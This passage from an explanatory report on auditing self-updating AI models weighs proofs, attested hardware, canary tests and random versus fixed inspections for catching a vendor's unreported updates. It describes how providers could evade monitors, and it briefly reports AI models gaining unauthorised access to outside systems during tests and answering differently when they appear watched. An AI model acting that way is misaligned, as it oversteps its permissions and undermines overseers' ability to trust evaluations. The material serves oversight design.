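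The auditor also has to trust the software. Anthropic's team proved key properties of the protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

Another problem with Sable is that each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A vendor that gave the bank's validator 20 proofs a day would reach that number in 1,000 days, so Sable suits open models better.

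A proof also covers only the model in the commitment. If the vendor had committed to an updated model, every proof would be valid even though the bank was using a version nobody had approved. The validator can recalculate an open model's commitment from the published weights, but for a closed model it would need to confirm at validation that the vendor made the commitment from the approved weights.

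### Choosing the right statement to prove

Proofs can cover training as well as answers. Nagaraj suggests that, for major updates, the vendor should prove that the new weights have moved back towards the region the validator approved. For small updates, where such proofs would cost too much, Nagaraj relies on signed answers and canaries. However, the proof for major updates concerns the distance between weights, which Nagaraj's own experiment showed to be a poor guide to behaviour. A vendor could truthfully prove that the weights had moved back while the model's decisions moved further from the approved ones.

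Even a valid proof can be uninformative. In a companion paper about groups of self-updating models that influence one another, *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026), Nagaraj considers having the firm prove at regular intervals that its current weights satisfy a stability condition. But if the firm's declared settings are stable, every possible set of weights satisfies the condition, and weights far out of control satisfy it most easily. The validator would therefore learn nothing about the weights from the proof. Nagaraj recommends instead proving a fact about the settings, once for each configuration. Before accepting any proof, an auditor should ask whether a badly behaved model could also pass.

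### Cheaper proofs that check less

Other researchers reduce the work by proving only part of each calculation. In Song's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider first commits to the values passing between all of the model's layers. The validator then picks a few blocks of the calculation for the provider to prove. Song reports that proving 5 of 163 blocks took about 21 minutes on Llama-2-70B.

If the provider used an entirely different model, almost any block would expose it. But the system picks only three of the five blocks at random, so a provider that altered a single block would face roughly a 2% chance of exposure per answer. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore doesn't claim that a few blocks authenticate a whole answer. The random choice must also come from outside the provider, after the provider has committed. Otherwise, the provider could keep trying until the choice missed the altered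 part.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster but less certain method. The provider commits to the model's internal values and later reveals a small selection of them. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. The method assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values. Experiments support this assumption, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed. It is probably weakest for a slightly retrained version of the same credit model.

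### Attested hardware

With attested hardware, the signing key belongs to the processor instead of the vendor. For the credit model, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The vendor loads the software and model into a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter.
2. The processor fingerprints what the vendor loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in.
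3. The validator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the latest entry in the hash chain.
4. Software in the sealed area signs each answer, and the bank rejects any answer without a valid signature.

If a vendor ran a different model outside the sealed area, it couldn't sign the answers, and if it ran the model inside, the fingerprint would reveal the switch. Nagaraj proposes training models in the sealed area too. At every step, the processor would sign fingerprints of the old weights, the change to them and the training data, so the vendor could not change the served weights without leaving a record.

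This protection depends on Nagaraj's three assumptions: the hardware works as the manufacturer promises, with no way to extract its key; the bank refuses every unsigned answer; and nobody alters an answer after it leaves the sealed area.

The last assumption is the easiest to break by accident. The attested model might approve an application, but a filter elsewhere in the vendor's product might change the approval to a refusal. A validator who inspected only the signed answers would see nothing wrong. The bank could guard against this by checking the signature against the exact decision on the loan officer's screen. If the product legitimately reformats answers, the reformatting software also needs to be in the sealed area.

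A fingerprint also identifies a program without showing what the program does. Someone has to read the code to confirm that it signs only the model's real answers and records every update.

Attested hardware takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Song cites measurements on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, where tokens per second fell by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with only one. But the auditor has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and trust that the chip resists physical snooping. The method also limits the vendor to certain processors, which Song says do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

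Attested hardware can make an audit easier to trust. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the auditor and the provider load the model, the test questions and the audit software into a sealed area. The hardware runs the tests, signs the results and publishes them in a public registry, where users can check that they are dealing with the tested model. A prototype ran typical safety tests on Llama-3.1 models. For the bank, this could keep the secret canaries hidden from the vendor and the weights hidden from the validator.

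### Computers outside the scheme

All of these records cover only the machines that the vendor has enrolled. A vendor could train a new version elsewhere and keep it ready, without making any entry until it loaded the model onto an attested processor. Physical signals from processors might help reveal such training without exposing weights or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports identifying training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Even a correct identification would show only that training took place, and the validator would still have to find out whether the new version ever reached the bank.

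## Why is continuous monitoring not enough, and how often should inspectors look inside?

Continuous monitoring is not enough because canary tests detect changes only in the answers to their own prompts, and logs contain only what the provider enters. An inspector with access to the weights and training records may find changes that both miss. Gaps in test coverage are a stronger reason to inspect than Nagaraj's proof that any test of a model's answers misses sufficiently small changes, since a small change may do no harm. How often to inspect depends on how fast a hidden model could change, which nobody can observe directly. Random dates work better than fixed ones against a provider that can undo a change before the inspector arrives. In a similar case, pollution near some American air monitors was higher on days when a published schedule had them switched off.

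### The detection-floor theorem

Every canary test needs a threshold, because a model's answers vary a little even when nobody has changed it. Suppose the validator treats any KL divergence up to δ as noise. Nagaraj asks how far the weights could move without crossing that line. If W stands for the current weights and ΔW for a change to them, the undetectable changes are

U(δ) = { ΔW : D( p(W) ‖ p(W + ΔW) ) ≤ δ }

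where p(W) stands for the model's answer probabilities and D for their total divergence over the canary set. The paper then defines the maximum undetectable drift as

ε*(δ) = sup { ‖ΔW‖ : ΔW in U(δ) }

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the ordinary distance between the old and new weights, and "sup" means the upper limit of those distances. The theorem is that ε*(δ) is greater than zero whenever δ is. This means that a test with any threshold above zero will miss every small enough change to the weights, in any direction.

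The proof takes three steps:

1. If the weights don't change, the divergence is zero.
2. The model turns its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which varies smoothly and never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. The divergence therefore changes continuously with the weights, without jumps.
3. A continuous quantity that starts at zero stays below δ for some distance. So there is a distance r such that every change shorter than r goes undetected, and ε*(δ) is at least r.

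The proof gives no formula for r. At the bank, for example, suppose the threshold is 0.001 nats and the canary set is a single application that the approved model accepts 90% of the time. The validator would miss a fall to 88.7%, which measures about 0.0009 nats, but would catch a fall to 88%, which measures about 0.002 nats.

Nagaraj also simulated the floor on the small 24-parameter classifier by moving its weights in 20 random directions, all at right angles to the direction that raises the model's error fastest, and counting the changes that stayed below 0.001 nats.

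| Size of the change | Average divergence (nats) | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.042 | 0 of 20 |

The divergence grows roughly with the square of the change's size, so the smallest change the validator can detect in these directions is about 0.03. To halve that minimum, the validator would have to cut the threshold to a quarter of its current value.

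The first row depends heavily on the threshold. In another of the paper's simulations, Nagaraj added slight noise to the weights to imitate hardware differences, and got a threshold of 0.000001 nats. A typical change of size 0.01 would have measured about 100 times that threshold, so the floor would have dropped to about 0.001. Both simulations let the validator read exact probabilities. A validator who sees only "approve" or "refuse" has to estimate them from repeated answers, which raises the floor considerably.

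The paper also argues informally that the problem should be worse in large models. A model may have billions of weights, while a canary test returns perhaps a few thousand answers, far too few to determine the weights. Nagaraj acknowledges that this doesn't prove any particular harmful change would go undetected. The simulation could not test the argument because its model had only 24 parameters. Its 80 inputs gave two independent probabilities each, and those 160 numbers were more than enough to determine everything about the parameters that affects the answers.

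### The dual-regime principle

Nagaraj bases the *dual-regime principle* on the theorem. Under this principle, validators should monitor a self-updating model continuously and also inspect its weights periodically, using attested hardware. Nagaraj presents this as a design recommendation, not a mathematical result. Monitoring would show inspectors when the model changed and by how much, so they could concentrate on those periods. Inspections would limit how much change could build up below the floor.

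This is sensible advice, but the theorem supports it less than it seems to.

### Does the theorem show a danger?

Any instrument with limited precision misses small enough differences, and the theorem does not show that the differences missed here matter. Their effect on the canary applications is small. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any probability to √(δ/2), where δ is the divergence. With a threshold of 0.001 nats, an undetected change can shift the chance of approval for any one canary by at most 2.2 percentage points. If it shifted all 80 canaries equally, the limit would be 0.25 points for each. At a bank with 50,000 similar applications a year, that is about 125 decisions, which many rules would treat as immaterial.

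A more serious problem is that ε* is infinite for every threshold in the paper's own softmax example. Adding the same number to every score leaves every answer unchanged, and that number can be as large as one likes, so undetectable changes have no maximum size. Nagaraj notices these shifts and correctly calls them harmless, but still describes ε* as a bound on undetected drift, which it can't be. The proof establishes r, the distance within which every change is undetectable, but a bound would have to be the distance beyond which every change is detectable. Measuring change in the model's answers would avoid this problem.

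The paper also warns that invisible changes accumulate between inspections, but whether they do depends on which version the validator compares the model with. The theorem measures each change from the current weights, so it describes a validator who compares today's model with yesterday's and can miss a long series of small steps. The paper's canary test compares the model with the validated version, so hidden change in directions the canaries can detect can build up only as far as the floor.

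### Changes that the tests don't cover

Continuous monitoring doesn't limit changes that leave the model's results on the canaries the same. Suppose an update to the credit model cuts the chance of approval from 90% to 10% for people with seasonal farm income, who make up one applicant in 500. For those applicants, that is a divergence of about 1.76 nats. A single canary from the group would expose the change at once, but a random set of 200 canaries has a 67% chance of including nobody from the group, in which case the test finds no change.

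More canaries help with a case like this. If the validator used 100 new ones every night, the chance of missing the group for a month would be about 0.2%. Rarer conditions are harder to catch. If the model behaved differently only when an applicant's written explanation contained a phrase that one in 100,000 people use, even 10,000 random canaries would miss it about 90% of the time.

The theorem about canary tests in Nagaraj's paper avoids this problem by assuming that any drift would show on the canary set. The paper's practical advice is more cautious, recommending extra inputs where decisions have serious consequences. But a validator can add such inputs only for groups it has thought of. Inspection can help here in a way that a more precise test could not, because the inspector can find out what the model learned from and then write new tests for the people that training would affect.

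The change is harder to find from the weights alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that inspectors will eventually check the parts of a model that produce a safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, instead of trying thousands of prompts. If 50 internal features produced refusals, inspectors could check whether each was still there after the latest update, perhaps before any answers changed. The initiative acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet exist, and that current methods mostly describe a model that is not being updated.

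Records of the weights have a different weakness. A self-updating model's weights fluctuate as it learns from random batches of data, and a steady hidden drift becomes visible only after it outgrows this noise. According to Nagaraj, the time this takes is proportional to σ²/μ², where σ measures the noise and μ the speed of the drift. If the noise amounts to 0.02 after a day and the drift is 0.002 a day, the validator needs on the order of 100 days, or 400 if training becomes twice as noisy. Taking readings every minute instead of every day doesn't help, because detection depends on how long the validator has watched.

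### How often to inspect

Nagaraj proposes a simple rule for the interval between inspections. If hidden changes can move the model at a rate of at most μ a day, and the validator will tolerate a total movement of ε, then the number of inspections per day should be at least

f = μ / ε

If hidden changes accumulate at 0.002 a day and the tolerance is 0.1, they could reach it after 0.1 / 0.002 = 50 days, so the validator should inspect every 50 days, or about seven times a year. If the rate doubles to 0.004 a day, the interval halves to 25 days.

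Nobody observes the rate of a hidden change. Nagaraj assumes a rate and warns that the inspection interval is only as reliable as that assumption. If the true rate were 0.01 per day, the model would have moved 0.5 by the 50th day, five times the tolerance. A validator could start from the fastest rate at which the model moved while its provider was reporting openly, but a provider hiding changes might train it faster.

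The rule is conservative for slow learning because it assumes that every day's change points in the same direction. If each daily step of 0.002 went in a random direction, the model would typically have moved only about 0.014 after 50 days. The rule has no such margin for sudden changes, since a vendor can replace a credit model in an afternoon and exceed any tolerance on the first day. Inspections can then only limit how long the replacement stays in use.

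The paper also suggests setting the tolerance equal to ε*. Since ε* is infinite in the softmax example, the rule would never require an inspection. A tolerance stated in terms of decisions would be more useful. If the bank will accept a shift of five percentage points in any group's approval rate, and judges that hidden learning could cause a shift of 0.1 points a day, it also gets an inspection interval of 50 days. It can then explain to its regulator what that number means.

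### Fixed and random dates

Suppose the validator can make about four inspections a year. It could inspect every 90 days, or it could inspect at random, with a 1-in-90 chance each day. The average gap is 90 days either way, but a provider that hides an update the day after an inspection has 89 days until the next one under the fixed schedule, while under the random one it could be inspected on any day.

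| How long the hidden update lasts | Chance of no inspection, fixed dates | Chance of no inspection, random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 72% |
| 60 days | 100% | 51% |
| 90 days | 0% | 37% |
| 180 days | 0% | 13% |

If inspection dates are fixed, the provider knows in advance when no one will look inside. In the earlier example, hiding an update for 60 days was worth $30 million. With random inspections, the chance of exposure is 49%, assuming that an inspector who came during those 60 days would find the update. Fines and other losses above about $61 million would then make hiding unprofitable. With fixed dates, the provider could restore the approved model on day 61, before the next inspection. An inspector who looked only at the current model would miss the update, so no fine, however large, would deter the provider.

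Random dates are worse than a fixed schedule for catching updates that go unreported by mistake. Such an update is equally likely to happen at any point in the cycle, so a fixed schedule will reach it after 45 days on average. A random schedule takes 90 days on average, because the chance of an inspection on any given day doesn't depend on when the last one was. Random dates also leave a 13% chance of going half a year without an inspection. The validator could prevent this by also inspecting whenever 180 days have passed since the last visit. The average gap would then fall to 78 days, with about 15% more inspections.

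Fixed inspection dates can also deter hidden updates nearly as well as random ones if the provider must keep every model version and records of when each was in use. An inspector who visits on day 90 can then find an update withdrawn on day 61, as long as the provider can't delete the evidence along with the update.

### When to use each kind of inspection

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out the best timing of inspections for a regulator that must pay for each one. In their model, a firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Its quality changes by chance, but effort the regulator can't see makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone, and there are no fines. The regulator wants the firm to make an effort all the time.

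The firm will do so only if the next inspection is always close enough to matter. The condition, at every moment, is

E[ e^(−(r+λ)T) ] ≥ q, with q = k(r+λ)/λ

where T is the time until the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the rate at which today's quality wears off, and k is the cost of effort. The letter E means an average over the possible inspection dates. With fixed dates, the condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, so the longest gap the regulator can allow is ln(1/q)/(r+λ). With random dates, the firm's prospects are the same every day, and the regulator needs an average of (r+λ)q/(1−q) inspections per unit of time.

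In one of the paper's examples, r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, so q = 0.22. If time is measured in years, fixed inspections must happen at least every 1.4 years, while random ones are needed only every 3.2 years on average. The random schedule provides the same incentive with fewer than half as many inspections. Fixed dates waste effort because the threat of inspection is stronger than necessary for most of the cycle.

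Fixed reviews work better when the regulator also needs information for its own decisions, such as whether to warn the public about a hazard. A visit a week after the last one would reveal little, so the regulator does better to space visits out. Varas and colleagues prove that purely random inspections are best if the regulator gains nothing from the information, and purely periodic reviews are best if the firm would make the effort anyway. Periodic reviews are favoured when inspections are cheap, and some randomness is favoured when inspections or the firm's effort cost more.

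When both purposes matter, the best policy can be a combination. After each inspection, the firm has a quiet period with no inspections, and when it ends the regulator inspects the firm with some probability. If the regulator doesn't inspect it then, the firm faces a constant chance of random inspection until its next one. With the same numbers and a quiet period of six months, a regulator of 100 firms would inspect about 21 of them when the six months ended and put the other 79 on a list for random inspection.

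A quiet period works only if today's misconduct will still be visible when the inspector comes. Hiding misconduct before an inspection, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing", is easy for an AI provider because it can restore the approved weights within hours. In the model, this corresponds to a high λ. If quality typically lasts a month instead of a year, the regulator needs 3.1 random inspections a year, or a fixed one every 48 days. If it lasts a day, even the random schedule requires about 91 inspections a year, which is too many for any team of inspectors but feasible for a nightly canary test. This is a better reason to combine the two methods than the detection floor, because frequent tests can catch changes that come and go, while inspections can catch lasting changes that the tests don't cover.

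The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. With large enough fines, occasional inspections would be enough to deter providers, and Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would strengthen the case for fixed reviews. They also assume that the regulator follows its plan. A regulator might be tempted to skip a random inspection of a provider it trusts, and outsiders could hardly tell. A regulator that supervises many providers can show that it is following its plan by inspecting a constant share of them each month.

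Random inspections have had measurable effects outside AI. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which injury rates fell by 9.4% at companies that the US workplace safety agency randomly chose to inspect, relative to companies it did not inspect.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The best evidence on predictable checks comes from the monitors that American states and cities use to measure fine particles in the air. Counties with too much pollution face stricter permits for factories and can lose federal road funding. To save money, states and cities ran many of the monitors only every sixth day, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates a year ahead.

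In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellites to measure particles on the other five days. The data cover 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and it almost disappeared after a period of clean air.

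The monitoring schedule is the most likely cause of the gap, since nothing else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle, and further checks support this. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites where a monitor later closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor operated and disappeared after it closed, because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy before a monitored day.

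At sites with a monitor running every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been chance. This suggested that doubling the frequency might solve most of the problem. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), using newer pollution estimates for 2014 to 2020, found a gap of about 9% at sites that ran every third day, and 4% at daily sites when their monitors were off. Its result for every sixth day was inconclusive. Both analyses found that air can be worse when nobody is measuring, but they differ on which schedule is most vulnerable.

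Neither identifies a particular polluter that cheated. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that air was worse on unmonitored days at 36% of the sites with intermittent schedules, but cleaner on those days at some others. It found no sign of malice at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses. It still stopped publishing the monitoring schedule in December 2024 and agreed to screen for monitors with suspicious patterns.

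For AI audits, the timing of the gap is more informative than its size. Pollution fell on monitored days mainly in counties close to breaking the limit. A provider whose model had drifted close to a review trigger would have a similar reason to prepare for an inspection. Changing a model back is also much easier than slowing down a factory, so the effect could well be larger for AI.

The provider shouldn't see the monitoring results as they arrive, either. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a state monitor every five minutes and allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor detected less. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access, but withdrew it after hearing a similar allegation. A provider that could watch its own canary scores could adjust its model in the same way.

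### Inspections after an alarm

Changes in a model can trigger inspections, so a validator doesn't have to choose every date in advance. Nagaraj recommends an inspection whenever the cumulative-sum alarm detects a large enough change, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests re-evaluating a model when it drifts beyond a set limit from its evaluated state. Inspectors can then use the log to decide which weeks to examine first.

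This approach leads to some unnecessary inspections, because a nightly canary test that the validator repeats before acting produces about one false alarm a year for each provider. A regulator of 50 providers would make an unnecessary visit nearly every week. The regulator could first ask the provider for an explanation, but this would give a dishonest provider time to prepare.

An inspection the morning after an alarm would also help the provider work out which of the previous day's applications were canaries. To avoid this, the validator can instead raise the daily chance of an inspection, for example from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for a month after an alarm. It then has a 96% chance of inspecting within that month, but the provider can't tell whether the visit was due to the alarm or to luck.

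### When the record is quiet

If alarms lead to more inspections, it seems natural for a clean record to lead to fewer. England has inspected its weakest schools every two years and its best every five, and the Netherlands gives some compliant firms "inspection holidays". In one version of Varas and colleagues' model, bad news can arrive between inspections, and the regulator also inspects firms with good reputations less often.

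In that version, the news comes from outside the firm, for example from customers' complaints or accidents, and the firm can't suppress it. But much of the information about an AI model comes from the provider's own systems. If a log with few reports made an inspection less likely, a provider could reduce its chance of inspection by not reporting.

Air monitoring has the same weakness, because state and local agencies run the monitors and can suffer if the readings are bad. An agency generally has to submit only 75% of its scheduled readings, and can enter a code to explain each missing one. In 2022, EPA staff found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors had a higher share of missing readings on high-pollution days than on other days. Equipment that fails in smoke could be one cause. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for another,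 that local governments skip monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. Manual checks are unlikely to show which explanation is right, because they cover so few readings. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA picked about 20 data points for detailed review. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimated that the agency had submitted about 446,000 on fine particles alone over the three years covered.

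An AI regulator that required telemetry to work only 75% of the time would let a provider's telemetry fail for 91 days a year. It should instead look more closely when data is missing, or when a model that used to change every week suddenly appears to stop changing.

Even a complete monitoring record with no alarms is only moderately reassuring. Suppose 20 of 100 providers are hiding an update. Monitoring raises alarms for 10 of them and false alarms for 4 of the 80 honest providers. Of the 86 providers without alarms, 10 (about 12%) are hiding an update. The regulator has learned a good deal, since the rate was 20% before monitoring. But if it inspected only the 14 providers with alarms, it would never find the 10 that hid an update without raising one, and providers would learn that they could escape inspection by not triggering alarms.

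The regulator should therefore reserve some inspections for providers chosen at random, regardless of their records. If it could carry out 20 inspections and used 14 to follow up alarms, the remaining 6 would give each provider without an alarm a 7% chance of a visit. This is a weak deterrent, and the 6 visits would probably find at most one hidden update. But random visits also help the regulator estimate how much the monitoring misses. If inspectors visited 50 randomly chosen providers without alarms and found no hidden updates, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such providers had one, provided that the inspectors would have recognised it. If they did find some, the regulator could use the saved versions to measure how fast those models had changed, and replace the assumed rate in the frequency rule with the measured one.

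## What does an invasive audit examine, and who should carry it out?

An invasive audit for unreported updates compares the provider's update log with the files on its servers, its computing bills, its past answers and the memories of its staff. Most mismatches can have an innocent cause, so the auditor needs several kinds of evidence that agree. The provider should not choose or pay the auditor. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, assigning and paying auditors independently, combined with random re-checks, cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Outside evaluators now work inside leading AI companies, but the companies still control much of what the evaluators see and publish. None of the assessments described below lists searching for unreported updates as an aim.

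### Inspecting the bank's vendor

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building an assessment around a specific claim that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. For the credit model, the claim might be that the update log lists every version the vendor has served to the bank since validation. The inspector arrives without warning and first has the vendor preserve its logs and current settings, so that nobody can alter them during the visit.

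The inspector then has to find every model that answers the bank. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that AI companies run many models at once, including test versions, internal tools and versions tuned for one customer. An auditor can correctly approve the best-known model and miss a riskier one. To look for others, the inspector can compare the bank's records with the vendor's logs. If the bank sent 60,000 applications last quarter and the logs show that the declared version answered 57,000, something else may have answered the other 3,000. A backup server might have taken over during a fault, or the vendor might have been trying a new version on a random share of applicants. The inspector can trace some of the 3,000 to the machines that answered them. A backup that ran the approved version would explain the gap, but a trial of a new version would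 be an update.

Next, the inspector uses their own software to fingerprint the weights on those machines and compares the result with the latest entry in the vendor's hash chain. A different fingerprint means a different file, but not necessarily a retrained model. The vendor may have stored the weights less precisely to save memory or split them across processors. If so, the vendor should be able to repeat that conversion on the declared weights while the inspector watches, and the result should have the same fingerprint as the served file. If it doesn't, the inspector can compare the weights one by one. Simple rounding moves each weight by no more than half a rounding step, so larger differences need another explanation. The inspector should also fingerprint the system prompt, filters and routing rules. Because a match covers only the day of the visit, the inspector needs backups and release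 records for earlier dates.

Training shows up in computing bills. Brundage and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for tracking a company's computing power to check that the company used it as described. Suppose the vendor rents 64 processors for a 30-day month, or 46,080 processor-hours. According to its records, 34,000 hours went to answering customers, 7,000 to training runs in the update log and 3,000 to tests. The remaining 2,080 hours, about 4.5%, could include a hidden training run, but they could also be idle time, crashed jobs or an abandoned experiment. The inspector can look for models saved during those hours and ask what happened to them.

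A bill can balance even if the vendor has made a small update. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 200,000 loan records of 500 tokens each would take 4.8 × 10^18 operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes, or 0.007% of the month's hours, which is too little to notice in a bill. The inspector should therefore also check which programs opened the training data. If the bank sent its repayment records on 2 March and a training program read them that night, the vendor should be able to show what happened to the resulting model, which it may never have released.

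Records can also be missing by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An inspector who finds a gap should therefore ask how the vendor searched before concluding that someone removed the records.

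The inspector can then rerun some of the bank's past decisions on the declared weights. The sample should come from the bank's files, because the vendor could leave awkward cases out of its own files. Some answers will differ by chance or because of rounding, so the inspector first needs to know how often that happens. Suppose 1% of decisions from the week of validation come out differently when rerun. In a sample of 200 later decisions, the inspector should expect about two differences by chance, and nine or more less than once in 1,000 samples. A changed system prompt or an updated document in the retrieval library could also cause differences, so the inspector has to restore both as they were on the day of each decision.

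The inspector should submit each application exactly as the bank did. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the effect as small on average, with more cautious answers for people who seemed to work at AI labs. A prompt that mentions an audit could therefore change the model's answers even if the provider hasn't updated the model.

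Finally, the inspector interviews the people who train, test and release the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that without access to staff, a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. The inspector might ask each release engineer separately to describe the last five changes, then compare their accounts with the log. If two engineers remember an urgent fix in early March that isn't in the log, the inspector can check whether it was an unlogged update, a change to another product, or a fix that never reached customers.

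If auditors found an unrecorded training job on 2 March, a different fingerprint in the 3 March backup and two engineers who remembered a fix, they would have strong evidence of an unreported update, but not that anyone hid it deliberately.

### What an auditor gains from deeper access

Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to judging software without being able to read or modify it. An AI system can receive far more inputs than an auditor can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain a decision helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

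White-box access helps auditors find problems more efficiently. They can calculate how each part of an input affects the answer and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. An inspector with both the approved and served versions of the credit model could search for the applications on which they disagree most. This might expose a rare change that random canaries would miss. The search is harder for text than for images because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, but Casper and colleagues cite several methods that work on language models.

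An auditor can also study the model's internal signals. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tell users what they want to hear about politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of answers that do or don't flatter the user. If a separate program can't work out the user's politics from the model's internal signals, the auditor has better evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers to them. At the bank, an auditor could test whether the model's internal signals reveal an applicant's ethnicity. Because these methods are imperfect, failing to find the information doesn't prove that it is absent.

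Outside-the-box access matters most for unreported updates, because only the provider's records can show when and why it released a change, and whether anyone considered reporting it. Internal test results can show what staff knew before the release, and they save the auditor from repeating those tests.

When *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* appeared in January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no published outside audit of the most advanced models that had gone beyond black-box access. They also worried that weak audits could give regulators false confidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that some questions may need deeper access but argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests carry less risk for the provider, and their results reflect how the system actually behaves. The second advantage is important when a provider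 may be hiding an update, because an auditor could study the approved weights and learn nothing about a different model that was answering customers.

### Providers' objections

Providers worry most that an audit could leak a model's weights, which are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the provider's servers and receive only the results. An auditor could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of results, so someone needs to settle disputes about particular requests. Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the provider's offices. Nuclear inspectors also work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies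 regularly recruit each other's researchers.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, including their canaries. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore looks for cryptographic and hardware methods that protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system on secured Nvidia processors, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small models that weren't in commercial use.

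To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers. The team reads a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would give one side an advantage. A provider can also divide its secrets among several auditors so that none sees everything. An inspection for unreported updates needs less access than most audits, because the inspector can compare fingerprints and rerun decisions without taking any weights away. Casper and colleagues suspect that some providers also object because a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

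Cost is a more serious obstacle for small providers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a leading AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A vendor with annual revenue of $40 million would spend 10% of it on four $1 million audits a year. Auditing one credit model should cost much less than auditing a whole company, and banks that use the same vendor could share the cost.

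These audits can take months, but the provider can usually keep serving its model in the meantime. An audit delays an update only if a rule makes the provider wait for the result. Disputes about access can cause longer delays, and a provider that wants to hide something has good reason to start one. Brundage and colleagues recommend mediating these disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they think auditors should draw an adverse inference, which they say is established practice in financial auditing.

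### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it would have cost to take the pollution readings.

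Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
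- An independent agency repeated 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the experiment also shows that the problem was not just a few dishonest auditors.

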